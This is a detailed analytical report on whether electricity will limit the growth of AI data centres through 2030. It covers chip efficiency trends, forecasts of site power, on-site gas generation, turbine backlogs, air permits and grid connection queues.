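The growth of the largest data centres gives another estimate of how quickly efficiency improves. The record for computing power in one data centre has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, while the record for electrical power has grown by a factor of 2.3, doubling every ten months. The ratio of the two gives an estimate of 1.43 for the yearly growth in computation per watt, close to the trend for leading chips.

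The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculates compute by multiplying that power by the efficiency of the chips the owner mostly buys. Dividing compute by power therefore returns roughly the efficiency used in the calculation. The check does show that companies are installing newer chips fast enough for their largest sites to keep up with the trend.

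The growth rates are also uncertain. When Epoch AI varied its data at random to reflect likely errors, the growth in record compute ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. If power had grown exactly 2.3 times a year, annual efficiency growth could have been anywhere from zero to more than a doubling. The true range for efficiency is narrower, because an error in a site's power usually produces a similar error in its compute.

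Colossus 2, an xAI data centre, is a somewhat better test because xAI disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. Epoch AI expected it to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its computers can now draw about 946 MW. That is 2.3 trillion FLOP/s per watt, or 1.7 times the figure for an H100 when its share of server and network power is included. The first Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, so efficiency rose about 1.33 times a year. OpenAI's figures give the same rate, since its compute grew about fourfold a year while its power tripled, but Epoch AI derived one of those figures from the other by assuming an efficiency gain.

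A rate of 1.3 to 1.4 at a fixed number format is therefore a sensible central estimate.

### What the difference means for 2030

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If compute grows at that rate, power has to grow each year by 2.5 divided by the growth factor of computation per watt.

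The table starts from the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computers could draw about 1,037 MW in November 2026, the most of any site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table shows how much power the largest site would need four years later. The last column assumes that compute at the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold each year, as it has since 2024.

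| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in power per year, if compute grows 2.5 times | Power of largest site in late 2030 | The same, if compute grows 3.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 times | 1.95 times | 15 GW | 46 GW |
| 1.4 times | 1.79 times | 11 GW | 32 GW |
| 1.8 times | 1.39 times | 3.9 GW | 12 GW |

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in 2025 that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They started from runs of 100 to 150 MW and assumed that training compute would grow about 4.2 times a year. They also assumed that runs would get 10% to 20% longer each year, which spreads the same work over more time, and that computation per watt would improve 33% to 52% a year. The 52% rate includes a switch to 8-bit training. These assumptions imply that power grows 2.3 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI and EPRI also considered the historical rate of 2.2.

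The 2.5-fold column covers almost the same range as this forecast, partly by coincidence. The forecast starts from a smaller amount of power and assumes faster growth. It also includes cooling, which would raise the table's range to between 4.6 and 18 GW at a site with Amazon's usual overheads. A training run may also use only part of a site, or several sites. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, so the forecast shows what developers would want if the trends continued.

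Current building plans best fit the middle of the table. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Computation per watt would have to grow about 1.5 times a year for the largest site's compute to have grown 2.5 times a year by then. If computation per watt grew 1.28 times a year instead, Fairwater would be about 20% too small to match that growth.

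Which constraint binds first depends less on individual sites than on how much power the whole industry can add. Patel expects the United States to add 20 GW in 2026. If the amount of new compute it adds then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would have to add about 290 GW in 2030 alone if computation per watt improves by a factor of 1.28 a year, 200 GW if the factor is 1.4, and 75 GW if it is 1.8. 290 GW is more than the capacity of all the gas plants the country built between 2000 and 2010. Someone who expects a factor of 1.28 therefore has good reason to think that power will slow the build-out before 2030, if nothing else slows it first. At 1.8, that could be much less certain.

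### If efficiency doubled overnight

If accelerators, cooling and the rest of the equipment all needed half as much electricity, the same number of chips could run at the same speed on half the power.

In the invented industry from the first section, there was money for 10 units of new compute, chips for 8 and power for 6. If computation per watt doubled, the same 6 GW could run 12 units. The industry would put its two million idle chips to use and then run out of chips, so it would add 8 units, a third more than before.

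Now suppose the industry had started with 10 GW, so that chips already limited it to 8 units. Doubling efficiency would add no compute. The chips would do the same work with 4 GW instead of 8 GW, and on Patel's figures the lower electricity bills would cut the cost of owning and running an H100 by only about 4%.

The thought experiment also shows why gigawatts are a poor measure of chip supply. If each chip drew half as much power, a gigawatt of data centres would hold twice as many chips, so Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt would rise to 110,000. His forecast of how many gigawatts of chips the world's EUV tools could supply would halve, even though factories were making as many chips as before.

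Real chips usually become faster and more efficient at the same time. With the same number of chips, replacing H100s with B200s would raise the chip limit by a factor of about 2.3 and the power limit by a factor of 1.6. But a B200 contains two large dies where an H100 has one, so the same wafers yield about half as many chips. If wafers are scarce, switching to the B200 adds only about 14% more compute, compared with 60% if power is scarce.

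### Would developers just use more compute?

Lovins expects more efficient chips and software to keep electricity demand below the forecasts. A common objection is that developers will use any savings to run more compute. EPRI's paper raises the possibility, in discussing its own forecast, that a breakthrough in efficiency would make compute grow faster instead of making power demand grow more slowly, especially if power is the limit.

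History supports the objection. Leading chips have become about 40% more efficient each year since 2019, but the power of the largest training runs has more than doubled each year. Something similar happened with training methods in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention for training models with around a tenth of the compute of comparable American ones. Every American hyperscaler then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year.

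If power is the binding constraint, developers will use whatever power efficiency saves to run more computation. If available power grows 1.79-fold a year, compute can grow 2.5-fold a year when efficiency improves 1.4-fold, and 3.2-fold when it improves 1.8-fold. The industry uses all its available power in both cases, so better efficiency would greatly help AI scaling but would not help households worried about electricity prices.

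However, developers can use the power that efficiency saves only if they can get more chips. If factories can't increase the supply of compute by more than 2.5 times a year, efficiency growing 1.8 times a year would leave power unused. The objection is therefore strongest when power is already the limit, and Lovins could be right about electricity demand if chips or money run short first.

### More agents per watt

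FLOP per watt can understate how much useful work a power supply allows, because chips can improve much more at answering requests than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 for this reason. Jason Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as fixing a program.

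Li's index assumes that an agent has built up 262,000 tokens of earlier work and has to process about 1,000 more, according to *ixbt.com*'s *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The chip caches intermediate results for the earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, but it has to read them repeatedly as it produces new tokens. SemiAnalysis describes how long conversations fill the HBM, so that operators have to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. A chip with more and faster memory can therefore serve more agents even at the same FLOP/s.

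By mid-2026, Blackwell chips and their upgraded version, Blackwell Ultra, made up half of the world's peak compute but about 73% of its capacity to run agents. In Epoch AI's model, the leading Blackwell Ultra system, the GB300, can serve eight times as many agents per GPU as the H200, which is an H100 with more memory.

If raw efficiency rose by a factor of 1.4 that year, the stock of chips needed about 1.9 times as much power and served 4.6 times as many agents, so the number of agents per watt grew by a factor of about 2.5. This greatly helps companies that sell inference. But each chip also served more agents, which raised the chip and money limits too. If the power, chip and money limits all rise by the same factor, they still bind in the same order.

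The gain is also unlikely to repeat. Epoch AI's model predicts that moving from the GB300 to Rubin will multiply capacity per GPU by only 2.2. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a slower increase than that of the total stock. The index also measures potential capacity and doesn't account for how mature the software is. In one test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the throughput the index implied.

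Nvidia claims that the GB300 can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. That is far more than Epoch AI's factor of eight per GPU, and the gap is even wider per watt because a GB300 draws more power than an H200. Nvidia's claim comes from a benchmark that the research firm Artificial Analysis runs with a real model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the test differs from Li's. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* says the benchmark counts only the power that accelerators and their HBM draw under load. GPUs account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so the gain for a whole facility could be quite different. Nvidia's figure is evidence of a large improvement on this kind of work, but it doesn't show that a whole site would need only a twentieth of the electricity.

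### Measurements to look for by early 2028

The thresholds below come from the growth rates above, except for the one on number formats.

| When | Observation | Power is less likely to bind if | Power is more likely to bind if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Rubin's peak 8-bit FLOP/s per watt, compared with the B200 | It is more than 2 times as high | It is less than 1.6 times as high |
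| First half of 2027 | Power of a Rubin rack, compared with a GB300 rack with as many GPUs | It is less than 1.4 times as high | It is more than 1.7 times as high |
| During 2027 | Agents per megawatt on Rubin, compared with the GB300 | There are more than twice as many | There are less than 1.3 times as many |
| End of 2027 | Number format for training leading models | A leading developer reports using 4 bits for most of a run | Developers still train in 8 or 16 bits |
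| Early 2028 | Compute at Meta's Hyperion, once it reaches 1,632 MW | It exceeds 3.7 million H100-equivalents | It is below 2.8 million |

Rubin follows the B200 by about two years. If efficiency grows 1.4 times a year, Rubin would be twice as efficient as the B200, and if it grows 1.28 times a year, Rubin would be 1.6 times as efficient. The comparison has to use the same number format for both chips, since a supplier can make a new chip look twice as good by comparing its 4-bit speed with an older chip's 8-bit speed.

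Epoch AI's 2.2-fold gain for Rubin is per GPU, so the gain per watt also depends on rack power. If a rack draws 1.7 times as much power, computation per watt rises only about 1.3-fold. Epoch AI projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents for Hyperion, which would mean that efficiency had grown by a factor of nearly 1.6 a year since Colossus 2. If it had grown by a factor of 1.28 a year instead, the same power would support about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

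Artificial Analysis publishes new *AA-AgentPerf* results as companies submit them, so these may include the first measured figures for Rubin. Early scores will probably understate Rubin's performance, because engineers need time to adapt their software to a new chip. A disappointing score in early 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence than the same score at the end of the year.

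## How far companies will go in burning gas on site

Developers will still need more power even if more efficient chips get more compute out of each gigawatt. In *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect the American grid to add about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, which data centres will have to share with every other customer. They also expect annual data-centre additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. They conclude that on-site power plants will supply well over half of new capacity from 2028. If so, the grid could fall far behind demand without limiting AI scaling.

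### What "behind the meter" covers

A site's meter sits where its wires join the public grid. Generators on the site's side are "behind the meter", so their electricity reaches the computers without passing through the grid. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) point out in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that the industry uses the term loosely.

Backup generators are also behind the meter, but they run only when the grid fails, so they don't let a company open a data centre sooner. Bridge power lets it open sooner by running the site until the grid connection arrives. xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis started this way. Some sites will never connect to the grid, including a campus Meta is building in Ohio.

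In Texas, Amazon instead plans a 1,200 MW data centre next to the existing Comanche Peak nuclear plant. It doesn't have to wait for new generators, but the plant's current customers will need electricity from elsewhere. Arrangements of this kind don't raise P, the power term in the first section's formula, for the country as a whole, because only new generation does that. By May 2026 the Texas utility regulator had approved two of them, with conditions. If the grid operator, ERCOT, orders it, the data centres must cut their use or switch to backup generators, and the power plants must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

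According to SemiAnalysis, onsite plants will power about 3 GW of American computers by the end of 2026, and manufacturers have taken binding orders for 75 GW of equipment. Outsiders can't check these figures because they come from a database that SemiAnalysis sells. But Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 GW of onsite power, so the figure for orders is at least plausible.

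Those 75 GW of generators would power about 46 GW of computers at the ratio planned for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas. The campus will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers, because the engines also have to power the cooling on the hottest days and some of them are spares.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Utilities mostly buy heavy-duty gas turbines of around 400 MW. In a combined-cycle plant, the turbine's hot exhaust boils water to drive a steam turbine, which makes the plant 50% to 80% more efficient. Delivery of the gas turbine takes three to four years, and building and testing the plant then takes another 24 to 30 months. A single failure can also cut off hundreds of megawatts, so an off-grid data centre might need a second plant as a spare.

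Developers in a hurry have therefore turned to smaller machines. An aircraft-derived turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground, while an industrial turbine is a simpler machine designed for use on land. Piston engines work like car engines, but the larger ones can be 14 metres long. Fuel cells produce electricity without burning the gas, by combining hydrogen from it with oxygen in a chemical reaction that also produces water and carbon dioxide. The table gives December 2025 estimates from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

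| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery and installation | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbines | 30 to 60 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months, then 2 to 4 weeks to install | Booked-up factories; inefficient at part load |
| Industrial turbines | 5 to 50 MW | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months | Less efficient; 20 minutes to reach full output |
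| Piston engines | 3 to 20 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months; larger ones take up to 10 months to install | Many units to maintain |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000 to $4,000 | Weeks to install | High price; cells wear out in 5 to 6 years |

Small units make it cheaper to keep spares. For a site that needs 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines of 11 MW or nine turbines of 30 MW. Either plant could still power the site if one machine failed while another was out for maintenance. But a 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines would need about 500 of them and roughly 40 services a week.

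AI computers are also a difficult load for a small plant. At the first Colossus, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these wear out turbine shafts, and xAI had to install 150 MW of batteries to absorb them.

### Electricity is a small part of the bill

In a December 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. They start from the premise that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The conclusion that power won't limit AI scaling also requires that buyers are willing to pay a large premium, suppliers can deliver the equipment and gas, regulators grant permits, and companies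 put up with the emissions and protests.

The first premise is easy to test. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. It costs about $50 billion to build and equip, by Patel's figure.

| Yearly cost of 1 GW | At 5 cents per kWh | At 15 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.44 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Building and equipment, over five years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
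| Total | $10.44 billion | $11.31 billion |
| Electricity's share | 4% | 12% |

Tripling the price of electricity therefore raises the total by about 8%. The increase is larger if the data centre costs less. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* puts OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the total would rise by 12%. But large data centres use only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, which lowers the electricity bill and makes the increase smaller.

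Fifteen cents per kWh is a realistic price for onsite power. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion. Spread over five years, that is about 11 cents per kWh. A small turbine burns roughly 10,000 BTU of gas per kWh, so gas at $4 per million BTU would add another 4 cents. If the plant ran for 15 years and its cost were spread over that time, the total would fall to about 8 cents. Interest and maintenance would raise both figures.

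Customers have also become less demanding about reliability. The need to make onsite power reliable is the main reason it costs more than grid power. The American grid is available about 99.93% of the time, so it fails for roughly six hours a year. Many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for only 99%, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators.

### What an early start is worth

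Buyers will pay the premium only if getting power sooner is worth it. Latitude Media's *Behind-the-meter generation is picking up traction* points out that chips lose value while they sit without power. If $50 billion of equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes $5 billion, as much as the whole power plant costs. A company that sees the delay coming can order its chips later, but it still gives up the revenue they would have earned during the delay.

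Estimates of that revenue vary widely. Pandey and colleagues say that an AI cloud company can earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, so opening 200 MW six months early would bring in at least $1 billion. Holbrook and colleagues say that selling a model's output can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt, which would pay for a power plant in 20 days.

The higher figure is far above the industry's average. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Exponential View estimated the industry's run-rate revenue at $175 billion in June 2026. That is less than $6 billion per gigawatt, partly because much of the capacity goes to research and training. Even at that average, opening a site a year early would bring in more revenue than its power plant cost, though not necessarily more profit.

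Builders have also become fast enough that waiting for power can delay them. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that xAI installed about 200 MW of cooling at its second Memphis site in six months, while the same work took 15 months at Abilene. A company that can put up a building in six months has good reason to pay extra for generators that arrive before the grid connection.

Smaller developers may be unable to pay for generators even when the project makes sense. They already find it hard to borrow without a rich customer, and customers want a credible opening date. To offer one, a developer has to pay deposits on the generators before it has a loan.

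### Turbine backlogs

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports that gas turbines in the United States take an average of six years to arrive. One cause is the blades, which have to withstand extreme heat and speed. Four Western companies make most of the blades and also supply aircraft manufacturers. The blades use rare metals, including yttrium, whose export China controls. Some blades reportedly take 60 to 90 weeks to make, and Musk has decided to make his own.

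Turbine manufacturers also remember earlier slumps. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, but that boom soon collapsed, and at its low point between 2017 and 2022 GE shipped less than 10 GW a year. Its successor, GE Vernova, has promised to reach 24 GW a year but won't enlarge its factories because, like the memory makers, it doesn't want to pay for capacity that might stand idle in a few years.

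Piston engines offer a way around the turbine shortage. They run at much lower temperatures than turbines, so most of their parts can be ordinary iron, steel and aluminium, and factories that build ship or truck engines can make them. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres a year ago and now counts 22. Caterpillar plans to produce nearly three times as many large engines as in 2024, and INNIO, which makes the engines for Shackelford County, expects its annual production to grow from 3.5 GW of equipment in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

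Anthropic found another way to avoid the wait. In late September 2026 it agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. The Financial Times first reported the deal, and Reuters could not verify the report. Some headlines called the generators turbines, but they could be piston engines. CNA doesn't specify the type, and Tom's Hardware says OnePWR had ordered them from Caterpillar, which makes both.

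The price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt, which is within the normal range for both aircraft-derived turbines and engines. The deal also covered engineering and construction, so Anthropic evidently didn't have to pay a huge premium to avoid the queue. OnePWR had placed its orders about two years earlier and needed money to complete them. At the Shackelford ratio, the generators would supply about 1 GW of computers and add around 7% to the cost of building and equipping them.

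But taking over an order doesn't create new generators, unless OnePWR would otherwise have cancelled it. In one resale of a turbine delivery slot, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more once all costs were included. Large turbines are therefore in shortage, because a higher offer mostly determines who gets the next one rather than how many are built. Engines are also expensive, but their high prices are bringing new manufacturers into the market.

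That may not be enough if, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, data centres buy more than 50 GW of onsite equipment a year by 2029. INNIO's planned 10 GW a year, plus 2 GW each from the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, add up to 14 GW. Caterpillar, Wärtsilä and others will add to this, but some of the equipment will go to customers other than data centres. The current orders look achievable over several years, but supplying 50 GW in a single year would require most of the industry to expand at once.

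The power plants also need transformers, switchgear and electricians, as do the data centres. SemiAnalysis expects the data-centre boom to leave the United States 288,000 workers short in 2027.

### Pipelines and gas prices

On-site generators need a pipeline that can deliver enough gas. Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in New Mexico, was due to get one on 15 August 2026, but the pipeline had no approved route by then. The pipeline company now promises gas by February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect it in April or May, and the full supply in mid-2028.

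Gas pipelines are easier to build in Texas because those that stay within the state need no federal approval of their route. Developers are increasingly building their own. The developer of a site in Sweetwater has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, which is very little compared with the cost of the computers.

The country as a whole would need much more gas. One contract in Texas provides 150 million cubic feet a day for about 750 MW of engines, or 200 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt. At that rate, onsite plants producing 50 GW around the clock would burn 10 billion cubic feet a day. Exporters of liquefied gas also plan to add capacity for 13.9 billion cubic feet a day between 2025 and 2029, according to *The Great Power Up*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that American gas production will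 have to rise by 10% to 20% for AI and by about as much again for exports. It describes this as technically possible and predicts that most of the obstacles will be institutional and regulatory.

Gas prices became a more urgent question in 2026, when war in Iran threatened shipments of oil and liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, Josh You concluded in Epoch AI's newsletter that a long crisis could slow data-centre expansion but probably wouldn't derail it. American gas prices could rise if foreign buyers compete for supply, or fall if high oil prices encourage more drilling in the United States, since many oil wells also produce gas.

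According to TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines*, analysts expect gas prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030. If the price rose from $4 to $12 per million BTU, the fuel for a small turbine would cost 8 cents more per kWh, or about $700 million more a year for 1 GW. That is 7% of the data centre's yearly cost, so it would hurt margins but wouldn't stop a company that expected to make good use of the computers. A year's delay to the pipeline would be a much bigger problem for that company.

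### Air permits and the xAI case

American air permits depend on how much pollution a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any regulated pollutant generally needs a full federal review, which includes modelling its effect on air quality and a period for public comment. The threshold is lower for combined-cycle plants and in areas where the air is already polluted. Regulators must by law decide within a year of receiving a complete application, but preparing the application also takes time.

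Gas plants for large AI sites easily exceed the limit of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Holbrook and colleagues consider a plant with pollution controls that emits 0.1 grams per kWh. It would reach the limit at about 259 MW, and at 1 GW it would emit about 970 tons a year.

xAI avoided part of the delay by building next to a state border. Its second Colossus data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres from Mississippi, and its power plant is on the other side, in Southaven. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were on trailers and supposedly temporary. In March 2026 its permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

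Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. A federal rule exempts portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year, but Holbrook and colleagues say it covers only piston engines, because all but the smallest turbines have to meet a separate emission standard. The Environmental Protection Agency confirmed this in January 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center is also contesting the site's permits.

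If the court rejects the exemption, xAI and other developers would no longer be able to install turbines first and apply for permits later. They could still use portable piston engines for up to a year, or apply for permits earlier, so bridge power would probably still be available but take longer to arrive. If the court also struck down the permit for the permanent plant, far more capacity would be at risk.

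New Mexico was less accommodating to Project Jupiter. In November 2025 the project's developer applied for two gas plants, each designed to stay just under 250 tons. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at full power, but the developer promised to limit it to 248.9. The state's environment department doubted it could enforce such a narrow margin, so the developer lowered both plants' limits to 245 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which should cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%, to 37 tons.

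The switch to fuel cells is good evidence that buyers will pay a large premium. If the turbines would have cost the usual $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, using fuel cells for all 2.45 GW adds $2.5 billion to $5.6 billion. That is 4% to 9% of the cost of 1.3 GW of computers and buildings, at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. But the switch did not get the project a permit. New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the permit process in August, and in September it refused to let the process resume even temporarily. The regulator had until 23 November to decide.

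In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its permit in 26 days for a fee of $900. The plant may never be built, because the permit doesn't require a customer, financing or a gas supply. Still, such fast permitting helps explain why SemiAnalysis expects Texas to host more onsite power than any other state. Permit rules are more likely to concentrate onsite generation in a few states than to prevent it, as long as those states keep permits easy to get.

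### Climate pledges and protests

Google and Microsoft set ambitious 2030 climate targets before the AI boom, and burning gas on site makes them harder to meet. Gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million BTU, so small turbines supplying a data centre with 1 GW all year would emit about 4.6 million tonnes. If removing a tonne from the air cost $100, offsetting these emissions would cost about $460 million a year, or 5% of the data centre's yearly cost. A company could afford that, but it might not be able to buy enough reliable removal.

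So far, the targets have not stopped either company. Google was long the hyperscaler most reluctant to use onsite gas, but it is now installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Texas. It also plans 900 MW of fuel cells and more than 1 GW of large turbines in Wyoming. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 GW of onsite generation in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron.

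Local opponents have more influence because they can use the permit process. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near the first Colossus after xAI installed its turbines. Cleaner equipment can also meet opposition. Hilliard, Ohio, appealed against an air permit for 73 MW of fuel cells at an Amazon data centre. Companies seem willing to accept criticism, so protests are likely to slow a project mainly when they persuade a court or regulator to act.

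### Could solar and batteries replace the gas?

If developers could run data centres on solar panels and batteries, they wouldn't need turbines, pipelines or air permits. The best working example is a small data centre in Sparks, Nevada, which the developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that the data centre was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, equivalent to about 70 hours of downtime a year. But the site has the grid as a backup, so it doesn't show that solar panels and batteries alone can run a data centre.

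If solar panels produce 20% of their peak output on average, supplying a steady 1 GW would take 5 GW of panels. Storing 16 hours of electricity would take 16 GWh of batteries, about 250 times as much as at Sparks. If installed panels cost $1 per watt and batteries cost $200 per kWh, the system would cost $8.2 billion, compared with about $5 billion for a gas plant. The extra $3.2 billion is only 6% of the cost of the data centre, and the site would save on fuel.

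So cost alone doesn't rule out solar, but the weather is a harder problem. Sixteen hours of storage covers a night, but a cloudy week would shut the site down unless it had another source of power. Short circuits are also harder to handle on a solar site. Engines and turbines respond to one with a surge of five to ten times their normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. The electronics that connect panels and batteries allow no more than about twice the normal current, so the site needs extra machines to supply the rest.

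Combining solar with gas could ease the permit and fuel problems, but it would do less about the shortage of generators. If the gas engines ran for only a fifth of the year, the 1 GW plant's nitrogen oxide emissions could fall from 970 tons to about 190 and stay below the federal limit, provided the regulator could enforce the restriction on hours. The plant would also burn 80% less gas. It would still need a full gigawatt of engines for cloudy weeks, along with a pipeline or large fuel tanks.

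### Evidence to expect by early 2028

The thresholds below are judgements.

| When | Observation | Power is less likely to bind if | Power is more likely to bind if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | First gas at Project Jupiter | It arrives by June | It has not arrived by October |
| Mid-2027 | Air permit for Project Jupiter's fuel cells | New Mexico grants it | The state refuses, or the process is still on hold |
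| When the court rules | Mississippi's exemption for xAI's temporary turbines | The court upholds it | The court rejects it |
| End of 2027 | American computers running on onsite power | More than 9 GW | Less than 6 GW |
| End of 2027 | Anthropic's 1.7 GW of generators | At least half are running | Less than a quarter are running |
| End of 2027 | Average wait for a new gas turbine in the US | It is below four years | It is still six years or more |
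| Early 2028 | Largest data centre running off-grid on solar and batteries for a year | It exceeds 100 MW | It is below 20 MW |

The most important figure is the capacity of computers running on onsite power. If American additions grow at a constant percentage rate from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, they will be about 42 GW in 2028. To match SemiAnalysis's forecast, onsite plants would have to supply at least half of that, or 21 GW. If onsite power starts from 3 GW at the end of 2026 and doubles every year, it will add only 6 GW in 2028. To match the forecast, it would have to roughly triple each year, reaching about 9 GW by the end of 2027.

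Shorter waits for turbines are good news only if manufacturers are producing more. Waits could also shorten because developers have lost their financing or cancelled projects.

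## How fast grid connections and local permission can be obtained

Most data centres still need the public grid, and those that generate their own power still need permission to build. "Grid reform" covers five variables that affect how soon they get a connection or permission: the rules for connecting large users, new generation, new transmission lines, payment for upgrades, and the consent of states and towns. Different bodies control each one. A faster application process adds little power if the region has too few power stations, and neither faster applications nor more power stations will help a project whose county won't let it build.

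### From application to energised site

A developer usually starts by securing land and asking the local utility for a connection. The utility or the regional grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new site added, to see which lines and transformers would overload. A further study covers how to physically connect the site and what that would cost. The developer can withdraw after either study. If it continues, it signs an agreement, pays for upgrades or provides collateral, and waits for the utility to build the upgrades. The site is energised once power can flow to its equipment.

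The best published data on connection times is for power stations, which go through a similar process. Works in Progress reports that the median power station waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. For large users in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, connection studies take about two years, according to UA.News' *US grid operator proposes speeding up new connections*. Buildings can go up much faster. The first 50 MW of a New Jersey project for the cloud company Nebius took 10 to 11 months, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

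| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid studies for a large user in PJM | About 24 months | PJM's current process |
| Grid studies for a power station | 34 months | Median for agreements signed in 2023 |
| Upgrades after the agreement | About 21 months | The 55-month median for power stations, minus the studies |
| Building a 50 MW data centre | 10 to 11 months | Nebius's site in New Jersey |
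| Whole project, from land purchase to delivery | Sometimes more than 48 months | SemiAnalysis |

A developer can build while waiting for a grid connection, so the opening date depends on the slowest step. If studies take two years and upgrades take 21 months, a site gets power after nearly four years, whether the building takes one year or two.

Withdrawn connection requests slow down the studies of other projects. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. When a project withdraws, the upgrades it would have triggered may drop out of the plan, and the grid operator has to redo any study that assumed them. One such restudy raised the bill charged to a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had opened. Grid operators now study projects in groups, so a single withdrawal changes less.

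### Why queues mislead

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. In October 2025, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had 143.5 GW of data centres in its queue. By April 2026 it was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of them from data centres. Another count of the total is about 474 GW. The state's record demand is about 86 GW. Britain's queue of large users rose from 41 GW to 125 GW in under a year.

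Chipmakers could not soon supply enough chips to fill the 474 GW of data centres in the Texas queue. TSMC's N3 output in 2027 would be enough for 17 to 28 GW of AI data centres worldwide, according to the estimate in the section on chips. Even at 28 GW a year, with every chip going to Texas, filling the queue would take about 17 years.

Developers apply for more connections than they need because applying is cheap and a good place in the queue is valuable. Some request connections for the same project in several locations, and others apply before they have a customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as phantom data centres. They consider the other 46 GW or so real, which is still more than half the state's record demand.

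A queue can grow because building has become harder. In *Election Aftershocks*, Nieboer (2026) expects local opposition to make developers pursue more sites as backups. A developer that needs five sites will file ten applications if it expects half to succeed, and twenty if it expects only a quarter to succeed. Developers already hold land for an estimated 272 GW.

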